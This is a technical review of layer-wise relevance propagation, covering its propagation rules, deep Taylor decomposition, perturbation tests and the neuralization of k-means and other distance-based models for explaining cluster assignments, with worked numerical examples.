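# Layer-wise relevance propagation for unsupervised models and transformers

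## How relevance propagation works and what it assumes of a model

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining individual outputs of a trained machine-learning model. It takes the score the model computed for one input and divides it among the parts of that input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a text. Each part's share, called its relevance, is positive if the part counted towards the score and negative if it counted against it. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for image classifiers. Researchers have since extended it to models that find clusters, flag anomalies or compare two inputs, and to transformers, the networks behind current language models. Nearly all of these extensions had to change the original rules for dividing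 the score because of how those rules work.

### Contribution and sensitivity

A pixel's contribution to a score is different from how much the score would change if the pixel changed slightly. The gradient (the slope of the score with respect to each input) measures the second. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) illustrates the difference with a linear classifier, whose score is a sum of pixel values $x_p$ times weights $w_p$. Sensitivity analysis assigns pixel $p$ the value $w_p^2$, which is the same for every image. A decomposition assigns it $w_p x_p$, which is large only if the classifier reacts to the feature and the feature is present in the image.

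A linear model's output is a sum of terms, one for each input, and these terms more or less show how much each input contributed. A deep network's output can't be split up this way directly, but the network consists of many small pieces that are almost linear. Each neuron multiplies the values from the layer below by weights, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through an activation function. This is usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero. LRP splits up the output of these pieces as in a linear model, one layer at a time.

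The procedure has two passes. A forward pass computes the score and stores the value, or activation, of every neuron. The backward pass sets the relevance of the output neuron equal to the score, then moves down: every neuron divides its relevance among the neurons that feed it, and every neuron in the lower layer adds up what it receives from above. The total should stay the same at each step,

$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_k R_k = \sum_j R_j = \dots = \sum_i R_i ,$$

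where $k$ runs over one layer, $j$ over the layer below it and $i$ over the inputs. This is the conservation requirement, which Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, compare to Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits. The whole thing is cheap. On VGG-16, a standard convolutional image network, they computed 204 LRP explanations per second, against 5.8 for Integrated Gradients (which averages gradients along a path of inputs) and 2.4 for covering up patches of the image in turn.

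Conservation alone does not make an explanation informative. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) points out that spreading the score evenly over all pixels conserves it, and so does assigning all of it to the first pixel. The information in an explanation comes from the propagation rule, the formula by which each neuron divides its relevance.

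### The propagation rules

Write $a_j$ for the activation of neuron $j$, $w_{jk}$ for the weight of its connection to neuron $k$ in the layer above, and $b_k$ for the bias of $k$. The product $a_j w_{jk}$ is the contribution of $j$ to $k$, and the contributions plus the bias make up the total $z_k$. The basic rule divides relevance in proportion to the contributions:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k} R_k .$$

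Suppose a ReLU neuron has no bias and two inputs, $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$, with weights 2 and −2. The inputs contribute 6 and −2, so the neuron outputs 4. If this is the output neuron, its relevance is also 4, and the basic rule assigns 6/4 × 4 = 6 to $x_1$ and −2/4 × 4 = −2 to $x_2$, the same as their contributions.

The trouble comes when contributions nearly cancel. Let them be 6 and −5.9, for a total of 0.1, and let a relevance of 1 arrive from above. The basic rule now sends down 60 and −59. These still add up to 1, but two such numbers can swamp everything else in the layer. Bach and colleagues therefore added a small constant ε to the denominator, with the sign of the total, which gives the ε-rule:

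$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_k)} R_k .$$

A small ε matters only where the total is close to zero. A large one reduces the relevance a neuron passes on. With ε = 4, the neuron that output 4 passes on 3 and −1, so half of its relevance is lost. When Bach and colleagues compared ε = 0.01 with ε = 100 on photographs, the larger value gave coarser heatmaps with less negative relevance. They attribute this to ε mostly damping neurons whose inputs nearly cancel, since these neurons produce much of the negative relevance. They checked this on a small number of images and did not claim that it holds in general.

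The γ-rule attacks the same problem by giving extra weight to contributions with the same sign as the output. In a ReLU layer those are the positive ones:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{\gamma\, z_{jk}^+ + z_{jk}}{\sum_l \big(\gamma\, z_{lk}^+ + z_{lk}\big)}\, R_k ,$$

where $z_{jk} = a_j w_{jk}$ is the contribution of $j$ to $k$. The superscript + leaves a positive number as it is and replaces a negative one with zero. The sum in the denominator also takes in the bias, if there is one. With γ = 1, the contributions 6 and −2 count as 12 and −2, which makes a total of 10, and the relevance of 4 splits into 4.8 and −0.8. In the near-cancelling case the rule returns about 1.97 and −0.97 where the basic rule returned 60 and −59.

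Letting γ grow without limit gives the z+-rule, which ignores negative contributions altogether:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{(a_j w_{jk})^+}{\sum_{j'} (a_{j'} w_{j'k})^+} R_k .$$

Here $x_1$ receives all 4 units of relevance and $x_2$ receives none. The z+-rule is a special case of Bach and colleagues' αβ-rule, which divides relevance separately among the positive and negative contributions, with weights α and β that add up to 1. Setting α = 2 and β = −1 would give 8 to $x_1$ and −4 to $x_2$.

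In practice, people use different rules for different layers. Samek and colleagues recommend the γ-rule for the lower convolutional layers, where it is robust because it favors positive contributions, and the basic rule or ε-rule elsewhere. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses the ε-rule with ε = 1 in the fully connected layers and the αβ-rule in the convolutional layers.

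### Deep Taylor decomposition and the reference point

Bach and colleagues gave no derivation for dividing relevance in proportion to the contributions or for favouring the positive ones, and they listed the justification as an open question. Montavon and colleagues answered it with deep Taylor decomposition.

A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function by its value and its slopes at some reference point $\tilde{x}$:

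$$f(x) \approx f(\tilde{x}) + \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\tilde{x}) \, (x_i - \tilde{x}_i) .$$

If the score is zero at the reference point, the terms of the sum divide the score among the inputs. Montavon and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a building, for which a good reference point would be the same photograph with the building blurred away and the trees and sky unchanged. Such a point is hard to find for a whole deep network because the search is an optimisation that takes a lot of computation and may fail. Samek and colleagues add that the search can end at an image that looks identical to the original but that the network misclassifies.

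Deep Taylor decomposition avoids the search by expanding each neuron separately. It models the relevance of neuron $k$ as its activation times a constant, $R_k = a_k c_k$, and looks for lower-layer activations at which the neuron just switches off. For the neuron with weights 2 and −2, that means any point at which $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal. Starting from the actual input (3, 1), four choices of reference point give four different answers:

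| Reference point | Relevance of $x_1$ | Relevance of $x_2$ | Corresponding rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2 × (3 − 0) = 6 | −2 × (1 − 0) = −2 | basic rule |
| (0.6, 0.6) | 2 × (3 − 0.6) = 4.8 | −2 × (1 − 0.6) = −0.8 | γ-rule, γ = 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 × (3 − 1) = 4 | −2 × (1 − 1) = 0 | z+-rule |
| (2, 2) | 2 × (3 − 2) = 2 | −2 × (1 − 2) = 2 | nearest zero of the neuron |

The basic rule compares the input with a reference point where all inputs are zero. The z+-rule uses a reference point that lowers only the input that excites the neuron. The nearest point where the neuron's output is zero is (2, 2). There, $x_2$ is higher than in the actual input, so $x_2$ receives relevance for being low. The ε-rule can also be described this way, with a reference point where the neuron is still slightly active. The output that remains at that point is the relevance that ε absorbs.

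The derivation replaces the choice of γ with the choice of a reference point, which is easier to argue about but still has to be made. It also treats $c_k$ as constant, although the relevance reaching a neuron depends on the lower activations through every layer above it. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, hold that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that a heatmap means little until one knows which assumptions produced it.

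Biases raise a related difficulty, since a bias adds to a neuron's total but belongs to no input. If the example neuron has a bias of 4, it outputs 8. The basic rule still sends down 6 and −2, and the bias keeps the other 4. In general, the bias keeps the fraction $b_k/z_k$ of the relevance under the basic rule. One can redistribute this remainder over the inputs, as Bach and colleagues suggest, or discard it. In *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) tested VGG-16 on 200 photographs and found that the biases absorbed on average 92% of the score under the basic rule and 16% under the z+-rule. The pixel values under the basic rule therefore added up to less than a tenth of the score, largely because positive and negative values cancelled one another.

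### Why the basic rule equals Gradient × Input

Gradient × Input is an older and simpler attribution method that multiplies each input by the gradient of the output with respect to it. In a network of linear and ReLU layers without biases, the basic rule provably gives the same result.

Write the relevance of each neuron as its activation times a factor, $R_k = a_k c_k$, and put this into the basic rule:

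$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k} \, a_k c_k .$$

If a ReLU neuron is on, its activation equals its total, so $a_k / z_k = 1$. If it is off, its activation is zero and it has no relevance to pass down. Dividing both sides by $a_j$ leaves

$$c_j = \sum_{k \text{ on}} w_{jk} c_k ,$$

which is the chain rule for the gradient of a ReLU network. The factor is 1 at the output, so at every layer $c$ is the gradient of the score, and the relevance of an input is $x_i \, \partial f / \partial x_i$. Gibaru and Nyiri prove the same for networks that also contain max-pooling, which passes on the largest of several values, and they allow biases by counting each one as an extra input.

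Three rules that all conserve the score can still rank the inputs differently, as a small network shows. It combines the earlier neuron, which outputs 4, with a second ReLU neuron that weights $x_1$ by −1 and $x_2$ by 4. The second neuron's contributions are −3 and 4, so it outputs 1. The score is the first neuron's output plus twice the second's, which is 6, so the neurons receive relevances of 4 and 2. Under the basic rule, the first neuron passes 6 to $x_1$ and −2 to $x_2$, and the second passes −6 and 8, so $x_1$ ends with 0 and $x_2$ with 6. This is consistent with the gradient, since a slight change in $x_1$ leaves the score unchanged. The γ-rule with γ = 1 gives $x_1$ 3.6 and $x_2$ 2.4, and the z+-rule gives them 4 and 2, so $x_1$ is the most relevant input under both.

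The identity also explains why the basic rule works badly in deep networks. Their gradients change erratically from one input to the next, much faster than the score, which makes the basic rule's results noisy. Samek and colleagues show that the γ-rule amounts to a smoothed chain rule, so it removes some of that noise within a single backward pass. Gibaru and Nyiri's measurements agree with this, as input noise too faint to see changed the basic-rule maps of VGG-16 by 1.5% and the z+ maps by 0.06%.

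### Perturbation tests

Researchers usually evaluate a heatmap with a perturbation test, because they have no true explanation of the network's output to compare it with. The test removes inputs in order of relevance and tracks the network's output score. If the explanation is good, the score should fall quickly when the most relevant inputs are removed first and hold up for as long as possible when the least relevant are removed first. Plotting the score against the share of the input removed gives a curve for each order. The area between the two curves is a single measure of the explanation's quality, and a larger area is better.

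Bach and colleagues ran the first such test for LRP on handwritten digits. They coded black pixels as 1 and white pixels as −1, and removed a pixel by flipping its sign. Flipping the most relevant pixels sharply lowered the score of the correct digit, while flipping pixels with relevance near zero hardly changed it. Some of the most relevant pixels were blank, and filling these in turned a 3 into an 8. This supports the heatmap, because the gaps on the left distinguish a 3 from an 8.

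The main weakness of the tests is that they create unnatural inputs. Altered digits may still look plausible, but altered photographs rarely do. When the score falls, the cause may be the loss of evidence, or it may be that the network was never trained on images full of grey holes. Bach and colleagues anticipated the problem and remarked that a grey box hides a flower well but not a grey road. Samek and colleagues filled in the removed pixels from their surroundings to avoid visible artefacts, but a similar problem remained. Integrated Gradients produced the steepest early drop of the methods they compared, yet a photograph of a dog that had lost 10% of its pixels, and most of its score, looked almost untouched. The method had found the pixels to which the network was most sensitive and had in effect built an adversarial example, an image altered just enough to mislead the network. Its steep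 curve therefore did not show that it had found the evidence for a dog.

Gibaru and Nyiri blurred square patches of the photographs in both orders. The area between the curves was 0.431 for the z+-rule, 0.053 for the basic rule, and −0.001 for a random ranking. This is strong evidence against the basic rule on VGG-16, but weaker evidence for the z+-rule than it looks. The z+ maps ranked the pixels almost identically whether they explained the network's top class or its runner-up (rank correlation 1.00 to two decimals, against 0.76 for the basic rule), and a map that covers the main object does well on this test even if it has little to do with the class being explained.

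Perturbation tests also need careful interpretation for a more basic reason. Relevance describes how the network computed its score for the original input, while removing a feature creates a different input with its own score. In the two-neuron network above, setting $x_1$ to zero raises the score from 6 to 8, and setting $x_2$ to zero leaves it at 6. The three rules don't predict these results and aren't designed to. Perturbation tests can rank explanations over many inputs, but a single disagreement between a test and an explanation is weak evidence against the explanation.

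### The first applications and the two assumptions behind them

Bach and colleagues applied LRP to fully connected networks for digits, to an existing convolutional network that sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, and to an older kind of classifier that counts "visual words", which are small recurring image patches. The heatmaps showed that the visual-word cat detector responded to fur, but also to wood and plaster with a similar texture, and suggested that the aeroplane detector used blue sky. *What is relevant in a text document?* (Arras and colleagues, 2017) applied LRP to text, using a convolutional network and a linear-style classifier over word counts (a bag-of-words model). It computed the relevance of each part of the input to each possible topic, so one word could count for one topic and against another.

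All these models suited LRP, because they met two conditions that many others do not.

One condition is that the model is a network, with neurons and connections along which to send relevance. Samek and colleagues ask for "a canonical sequence of layers", such as convolutions, ReLUs and pooling in alternation. Strict layering is not necessary, however, because Gibaru and Nyiri state the rules for any network without loops, including those whose connections skip layers. A clustering model such as k-means stores a few centre points and assigns each input to the nearest, so as written it has no network for the backward pass to use. Neuralization rewrites such a model as an equivalent network without retraining it.

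The other condition is that each layer consists of weighted sums followed by simple activations. Bach and colleagues put it a little more generally. The rules apply directly if a neuron computes

$$a_k = g\Big(\sum_j h_{jk}(a_j)\Big) ,$$

so that each input enters through a term of its own. That term is the contribution on which the rules base the shares. The function $g$ can be almost anything, because the rules take $R_k$ as given and never look at the shape of $g$. Max-pooling fits as a limiting case. A layer that rescales each neuron by the activity of its neighbours does not fit, and there Bach and colleagues fell back on a Taylor approximation. The attention and normalisation layers of a transformer fall outside the condition for much the same reason, since they multiply or divide quantities that all depend on the input.

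Milder departures can also cause problems. ConvNeXt-Tiny is a recent convolutional network whose activations, unlike those of ReLU layers, can be negative. Gibaru and Nyiri found that the z+-rule lost 45% of this network's score in the median photograph. The loss occurred where the network adds two negative values, because the rule then has no positive contribution to which it can assign relevance. The basic rule conserved the score but no longer matched Gradient × Input, with a rank correlation of 0.12 between the two.

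## Explaining cluster assignments

Clustering methods sort data into groups without using labels. One of the best known is k-means, which represents each cluster by a centre point, or centroid. It places the centroids so that the squared distances between the data points and their nearest centroids add up to as little as possible. After training, the list of centroids is the entire model. It assigns a point $x$ to cluster $c$, with centroid $\mu_c$, if

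$$\|x-\mu_c\|^2 < \|x-\mu_k\|^2 \quad \text{for every other cluster } k .$$

People usually cluster data to learn about it, but they learn little from the assignment alone. When there are thousands of features, looking at the centroid or at typical members does not show which features put a given point in its cluster.

K-means has no network, and it also has no score for LRP to divide among the features, because it outputs only a cluster number. The squared distance to the centroid could serve as a score, since it is a sum with one term per feature, but it measures how badly a point fits its own cluster and ignores the other clusters. For example, a point at a squared distance of 2 from its own centroid is securely assigned if its squared distance to the next-nearest centroid is 10, but borderline if that distance is 2.1.

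Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues (2019), in *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks*, explained cluster assignments in two steps. They rewrote the trained model as a neural network with the same output, which they call neuralization, and then ran LRP on that network. They call the whole procedure NEON (neuralization-propagation). Earlier work had trained decision trees to imitate a clustering and then interpreted the trees, but such a tree can disagree with the original model. Neuralization avoids this because it uses only algebra. Naumann, Kauffmann and Montavon (2025), in *Wasserstein Distances Made Explainable*, say the main difference between the two approaches is that neuralization needs no training step.

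### The network inside k-means

The derivation starts from a soft version of k-means, which gives every cluster a probability that falls with the squared distance $o_k = \|x-\mu_k\|^2$:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp(-\beta\, o_c)}{\sum_k \exp(-\beta\, o_k)} .$$

The constant β, called the stiffness, sets how sharply the probability falls. As it grows, the nearest cluster takes all the probability and ordinary k-means returns. For the score, Kauffmann and colleagues take the log odds of membership. This is zero when the probability is one half, and it keeps growing where the probability itself levels off near 1. Inserting the formula for $P_c$ gives

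$$f_c = \log\frac{P_c}{1-P_c} = -\log \sum_{k \neq c} \exp\big(-\beta\,(o_k - o_c)\big) .$$

The right-hand side is β times a soft minimum. Soft min-pooling is a smooth version of taking the smallest of several values,

$$\mathrm{smin}_k\{h_k\} = -\frac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_k \exp(-\beta h_k) ,$$

and it approaches the true minimum as β grows. The score is therefore high only if the point is much closer to its own centroid than to every competing one, and the nearest competitor matters most.

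The values that enter the soft minimum turn out to be linear. Each is a difference of two squared distances, in which the term $\|x\|^2$ cancels:

$$h_k = \|x-\mu_k\|^2 - \|x-\mu_c\|^2 = 2(\mu_c-\mu_k)^\top x + \|\mu_k\|^2 - \|\mu_c\|^2 .$$

The network for cluster $c$ has one linear neuron for each competing cluster $k$, with weights $w_k = 2(\mu_c-\mu_k)$, and one pooling neuron on top. The centroids determine all the weights and biases. Each cluster needs its own network, because a network only tests whether a point belongs to one particular cluster rather than any of the others.

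For example, suppose a cluster has its centroid at (0, 0), its competitors have theirs at (4, 0) and (0, 6), and β = 0.1. The squared distances from the point (1, 1) to these centroids are 2, 10 and 26, so the competitors' squared distances are larger by 8 and 24. The linear neurons compute the same differences. The first has weights (−8, 0) and bias 16, so it outputs −8 + 16 = 8, and the second has weights (0, −12) and bias 36, so it outputs −12 + 36 = 24. The cluster score is $-\log(e^{-0.8} + e^{-2.4}) \approx 0.616$, which corresponds to a 65% probability that the point belongs to the cluster.

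With more than one competitor, a soft minimum always lies below the true minimum. At β = 0.04, the score in the example would be about −0.10 because the two competitors together would have more than half of the probability, even though (0, 0) is still the nearest centroid. So the soft network reproduces soft k-means exactly, but its score can be negative for a point that ordinary k-means assigns to the cluster. In a December 2021 revision of their article, which *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems* published the following year, Kauffmann and colleagues replaced the soft minimum in the forward pass with the ordinary one. The score in the example is then 8, and a score is positive exactly when k-means assigns the point to the cluster.

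### Dividing the score among the competitors

The backward pass begins at the pooling neuron, which takes a minimum over its inputs. The usual rules divide relevance among the terms of a sum, so they don't apply to a minimum. Kauffmann and colleagues derive each input's share with deep Taylor decomposition, which requires a reference point where the pooled value is zero.

A convenient one exists because of how the soft minimum responds to a uniform shift. Lowering all its inputs by the same amount $t$ lowers its output by exactly $t$, and the slopes stay the same along the way:

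$$p_k = \frac{\partial\, \mathrm{smin}}{\partial h_k} = \frac{\exp(-\beta h_k)}{\sum_{j \neq c} \exp(-\beta h_j)} .$$

A first-order expansion along this line therefore has no error. In the example the soft minimum of 8 and 24 is 6.16. Subtracting 6.16 from both gives 1.84 and 17.84, whose soft minimum is zero, and this is the reference point. Every competitor has moved the same distance, so only the slopes distinguish their contributions, and the rule is

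$$R_k = p_k f_c .$$

The slopes add up to 1, so the rule conserves relevance. Here they are 0.832 and 0.168, so the competitors receive about 0.513 and 0.103 of the total relevance of 0.616. If the forward pass uses the ordinary minimum, the score is 8, and the same shares divide it into 6.66 and 1.34.

Most of the relevance goes to the nearest competitor, and β determines how much. At β = 0 all competitors receive the same amount, while at β = 1 the farther competitor in the example would receive about a ten-millionth of the relevance. Values in between keep distant, irrelevant clusters out of the explanation and let it change smoothly as a point moves from near one competitor to near another. The revised version sets β to one divided by the average score over the dataset. This value was close to the best one in most of the tests, and a poor choice of β usually made the results only slightly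 worse.

The next step approximates $p_k$ as a constant, although it depends on the input. Kauffmann and colleagues justify this with a proof for the case where β is large and one competitor is clearly nearer than the others, so the approximation is weakest for points about equally far from two competitors.

### The reference point in the linear layer

Each linear neuron now has to divide its relevance among the features. For a reference point $\tilde{x}$, feature $i$ receives

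$$R_i = \sum_{k \neq c} \frac{w_{ik}\,(x_i - \tilde{x}_i)}{h_k}\, R_k .$$

The simplest choice, and the first one in the 2019 version, is $\tilde{x} = 0$, which is the basic rule. In the example it gives the two coordinates −0.513 and −0.052. Both of them count against a cluster to which the point plainly belongs, and the biases keep the missing 1.18. (The 2019 formula also adds a correction to the bias, which would make the two values −0.666 and −0.202.)

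Zero is the cluster's centroid here, so the rule compares the point with a perfect member, and any actual member looks worse. In other datasets, zero could be anywhere. Moving the three centroids and the point by 10 along both axes leaves the clustering unchanged but lowers the relevance of the first coordinate to −5.64. Kauffmann and colleagues warned that zero can lie far from the data and produce negative scores. For neuron activations and pixels, they pointed to rules with closer reference points, including the z+-rule.

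For each competitor $k$, the revised version uses the midpoint between the two centroids, $m_k = (\mu_c+\mu_k)/2$. This point lies on the boundary between the two clusters, where $h_k$ is zero, so the bias receives no relevance. The midpoints in the example are (2, 0) and (0, 3).

| Reference point | Relevance of $x_1$ | Relevance of $x_2$ | Kept by the biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| zero | −0.513 | −0.052 | 1.180 |
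| zero, after moving everything by (10, 10) | −5.639 | −0.569 | 6.824 |
| midpoints, before or after the move | 0.513 | 0.103 | 0 |

The midpoint rule also has a plain meaning. A little algebra shows that

$$w_{ik}(x_i - m_{ik}) = (x_i-\mu_{ik})^2 - (x_i-\mu_{ic})^2 ,$$

so the rule credits a feature for being closer to its own centroid than to the competitor's. In the example each competitor differs from the cluster along one axis only, which is why its relevance goes to a single coordinate. Had the first competitor been at (4, 1), the two terms would have been 8 and −1, and the second coordinate would have counted against the cluster because it equals the competitor's value.

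Kauffmann and colleagues prove that with only two clusters, the result equals the Shapley value, which is a feature's average effect on the output over all possible orders in which features replace their reference values one at a time. This agreement is reassuring, but it is a weak test because the whole network is then a single linear function.

### Kernel and deep k-means

Ordinary k-means can only separate two clusters with a flat boundary. Kernel k-means removes this restriction by comparing points in a transformed space. With the common Gaussian kernel, the similarity of two points is $\exp(-\lambda\|x-x'\|^2)$, where λ sets how quickly it fades. In Kauffmann and colleagues' rewriting, the distance from a point to a cluster becomes a soft minimum over the cluster's members,

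$$o_k = \mathrm{smin}_{j \in \mathcal{C}_k}\{\|x-x_j\|^2\} + \text{constant} ,$$

with λ in place of β. A point is thus far from a cluster if it is far from all of its members.

This gives a four-layer network. It computes the distance to every member, pools the distances within each cluster, subtracts the pooled distance of cluster $c$ from those of its competitors, and pools again over the competitors. The output is correct, but the first layer computes squared distances instead of weighted sums. Its neurons therefore no longer detect any particular direction in the input space, and the network lacks the linear layer that made the k-means explanation work.

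Reordering the operations brings the linear layer back. Let $u_s$ be the squared distances to the competitor's members and $v_r$ those to the cluster's own members. Instead of subtracting one minimum from the other, the network can subtract first and pool afterwards:

$$\min_s u_s - \min_r v_r = \min_s \max_r\,(u_s - v_r) .$$

Suppose the competitor's distances are 10 and 13 and the cluster's own are 2 and 5. The left side is 10 − 2 = 8. On the right, the differences are 8 and 5 for the first competing member and 11 and 8 for the second, so the maxima are 8 and 11, and the smaller is also 8. The same identity holds for soft minima and maxima. Each difference is between two squared distances, so $\|x\|^2$ cancels as before, and the first layer is linear with weights $2(x_i-x_j)$. The next three layers take a soft maximum over the cluster's own members, a soft minimum over the competitor's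 members and a soft minimum over competitors. The pooling rule applies to all three, with the sign of the exponent reversed for the maximum.

The new order needs one linear neuron for each pair of points. For two clusters of 1,000 members each, that means a million neurons, compared with 2,000 distances in the original order. The usual remedy is to represent each cluster by a few typical points, and Kauffmann and colleagues recommend about ten. They also found that some relevance can reach pair neurons that are barely active and so give no useful direction. For these neurons, they pass on only part of the relevance and discard the rest, so relevance is no longer strictly conserved.

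The kernel network reproduces the cluster assignments exactly when the centroids are scaled to unit length in the transformed space, as the 2019 version assumes. The revised version also covers plain kernel k-means, but there the network's decision rule matches the algorithm's only if all clusters are about equally spread out.

Deep k-means is easier because the two k-means layers only have to be added on top of an existing network. That network turns the input into a vector of activations, and k-means clusters these vectors. Relevance passes through the k-means layers by the new rules and then through the existing network by the standard ones. The revised version adds networks for methods that compute cluster probabilities directly, such as SCAN, which clusters images without labels.

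### Tests on handwritten digits and tabular data

Kauffmann and colleagues first tested NEON on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They fixed one cluster for each digit and fitted the three kinds of model to these clusters, so the models did not have to discover them. Standard k-means, which used the average image of each digit as its centroid, reached an accuracy of 0.63. Kernel k-means with ten typical points per digit and deep k-means with a three-layer network both exceeded 0.9. The heatmaps of the two more accurate models followed the strokes closely, while those of standard k-means were uneven and followed them only partly.

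For a 3, the heatmaps highlighted the same gaps on the left that Bach and colleagues had found in a classifier. Each competing cluster has its own neuron, so its part of the explanation could also be shown separately. A vertical bar distinguished a 0 from the competing 1, and a stroke at the top distinguished it from the 3.

The perturbation test compared NEON with four methods that don't use the new network. NEON did better than the squared gradient and Gradient × Input, but worse than two methods that first search for the nearest image at which the cluster score falls to zero. One of these divides the score in proportion to the squared differences between the image and this reference, and the other applies Integrated Gradients along the line between them. The test gave both methods an advantage, as the paper notes, because it replaced removed pixels with those of the same reference image.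 Their better results are therefore weak evidence against NEON, but the test can't show which method would do best under neutral conditions. NEON also takes much less computation because it needs no search.

The revised version replaces the MNIST test with a broader one that uses seven baselines and 16 combinations of model and data. The test starts from an empty data point and adds features from most to least relevant, filling in the rest with plausible values (or with zeros for the deep models). The score, from 0 to 100, measures how much of the time the point is in its original cluster. NEON came first in 14 of the 16 cases.

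NEON's margins over the baselines were often small, though. On census data it scored 95.21, while ranking features by their squared values scored 95.12, and on sales data the squared values were slightly ahead. That baseline doesn't use the clusters. Because the features had an average of zero, it picks out the unusual ones, which seems to be nearly enough for many cluster models. NEON's advantage was clearer for deep clustering of photographs. With 100 clusters, for instance, it scored 65.1 and the best baseline scored 53.3. Its worst result was on the SCAN model with 1,000 clusters, where it scored 23.4, about the same as a random ranking (23.0). The authors report that a larger γ in the convolutional layers fixed this.

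One baseline helps isolate the value of the pooling rule. It compares a point with its own centroid and the nearest competing one, feature by feature, using the difference of squares given above. It is identical to the midpoint rule with infinite stiffness, when the nearest competitor takes all the relevance. NEON was 1.7 to 4.0 points better on the five datasets where this baseline was tested, so considering several competitors brings a modest but consistent gain. As expected, the two methods tied when there were only two clusters.

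### Using the explanations

In the newsgroup study, Kauffmann and colleagues asked whether explanations can show that a clustering is useful even when it scores badly on the usual measure. They took messages posted to 20 online discussion groups around 1996, represented each message by the average of its word vectors (lists of numbers that encode a word's meaning), and ran kernel k-means. The purity was only 45%, meaning that the clusters agreed poorly with the groups where people had posted the messages.

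An explanation in terms of word-vector dimensions would be unreadable. Averaging the word vectors is a linear operation, and so is the first layer of the kernel network, so the two are merged into one linear layer that takes every word as a separate input. Adding up the relevance of a word's dimensions then gives one number per word. In two messages from different groups that were assigned to the same cluster, "evidence" had high relevance, along with words such as "court", "warrant" and "illegal". Another pair consisted of a discussion of motorcycles and an advertisement for a bike rack, with high relevance for "bike", "car" and brand names. The paper concludes that the clusters are meaningful and that purity understates their quality.

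The examples show that some disagreements with the labels are reasonable, but not how many, because they are only a handful of messages that the authors selected. The revised version replaces purity with the adjusted Rand index, which corrects for chance agreement, and reports 32%, compared with 45% when the same model had its assignments fixed to the true labels. Even with the true labels supplied, then, the model could not reproduce them well. The revised version also has new examples, one of which is less favourable than the authors suggest. A message arguing that morals, unlike atoms, can't be observed shares a cluster with one about the orbit of Mercury because of words like "atoms" and "smallest". The explanation shows why the model grouped them, but a reader may well decide that the grouping is wrong.

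Wand, Heßler and Kamps (2022) applied NEON to the stock market in *Identifying Dominant Industrial Sectors in Market States of the S&P 500*. Earlier research had sorted trading days into eight market states according to how strongly the prices of different companies moved together. Wand and colleagues grouped 249 companies into ten sectors, which gives 45 correlations between sectors, and clustered the days from 1992 to 2012. They used ordinary k-means instead of the hierarchical version common in that research so that they could apply NEON.

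NEON explains one day at a time, so Wand and colleagues counted how often each correlation was the most relevant one within a state. A few correlations dominated each state, often ones involving the energy or information technology sector. These weren't necessarily the strongest or weakest correlations, since relevance depends on what separates a state from the others. As a check, they took the top correlation of each state and trained small neural networks to predict the state from these eight alone. The networks got 89.5% of the days right, clearly more than networks trained on eight random correlations from the rest. Neighbouring days share most of their 40-day measuring window, which may inflate the accuracy, but it should do so just as much for the random selections.

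Clustering can also summarise what a neural network computes. Kauffmann and colleagues grouped the activations of VGG-16 at different positions in an image into eight clusters and traced each cluster back to the pixels. For a painting of dogs playing poker, the clusters in a middle layer corresponded to edges, fur and the green background, and those in the last layer to objects such as the lamp and the dogs. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) adopts this clustering step to explain a classifier, measuring the joint relevance of pairs of clusters, one from an early layer and one from a late layer. For a photograph of a goldfish, the most relevant pairs corresponded to distinct parts of the image.

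### Other distance-based models

Several popular clustering algorithms have no centroids, such as DBSCAN, which looks for dense regions, and hierarchical clustering, which merges points step by step. Kauffmann and colleagues suggest fitting a kernel k-means network to the clusters these algorithms produce, then explaining the network. This brings back the training step and the risk of explaining a model that works differently from the original algorithm. They argue that the risk is smaller than with a generic classifier because both the network and the original algorithm work with distances between points, but they tested only the k-means family.

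Researchers have applied the same rewriting to other models that compare distances. Naumann and colleagues apply it to the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart two datasets are by finding the way to move one onto the other with the least total movement. Their network treats the optimal matching between the datasets as fixed, so it reproduces the distance but doesn't account for how the matching would change if the data did.

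*Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2025) extends neuralization to support vector machines, which weigh a point's similarity to selected training examples, and to k-nearest-neighbour classifiers, which take a majority vote among the closest examples. Both become networks of linear neurons, one for each pair of examples from opposite classes, followed by pooling. For support vector machines, applying plain Gradient × Input to the rewritten network instead of the original function improved the explanations on all 11 datasets, and the LRP rules improved them further. Neuralization therefore helps even without LRP, because the original function flattens out near the training examples and its gradient there is misleading.

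Bley and colleagues varied the reference point between zero and the midpoint and found that intermediate positions worked best. Zero is less arbitrary in their experiments than in the example above, because they standardised the data so that zero was the average data point. They recommend a reference point at zero for smooth models and close to the midpoint for sharply varying ones.

They also avoided the quadratic computation over pairs. The share an example receives within its class doesn't depend on its partner, so the sum over pairs splits into two separate sums, and an explanation takes about as much computation as two evaluations of the classifier. The pair scores in kernel k-means are also differences of two squared distances, so the same shortcut should work there.

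## Explaining anomaly scores

A cluster score compares a point's distance to its own centroid with its distances to the other centroids. Anomaly detectors have no such groups to compare, because their training data usually consist of normal examples only, such as photographs of intact products. The detector learns what normal data look like and gives each new point a score that rises with its distance from them. Dividing this score among the features can show an inspector which part of a product seems faulty.

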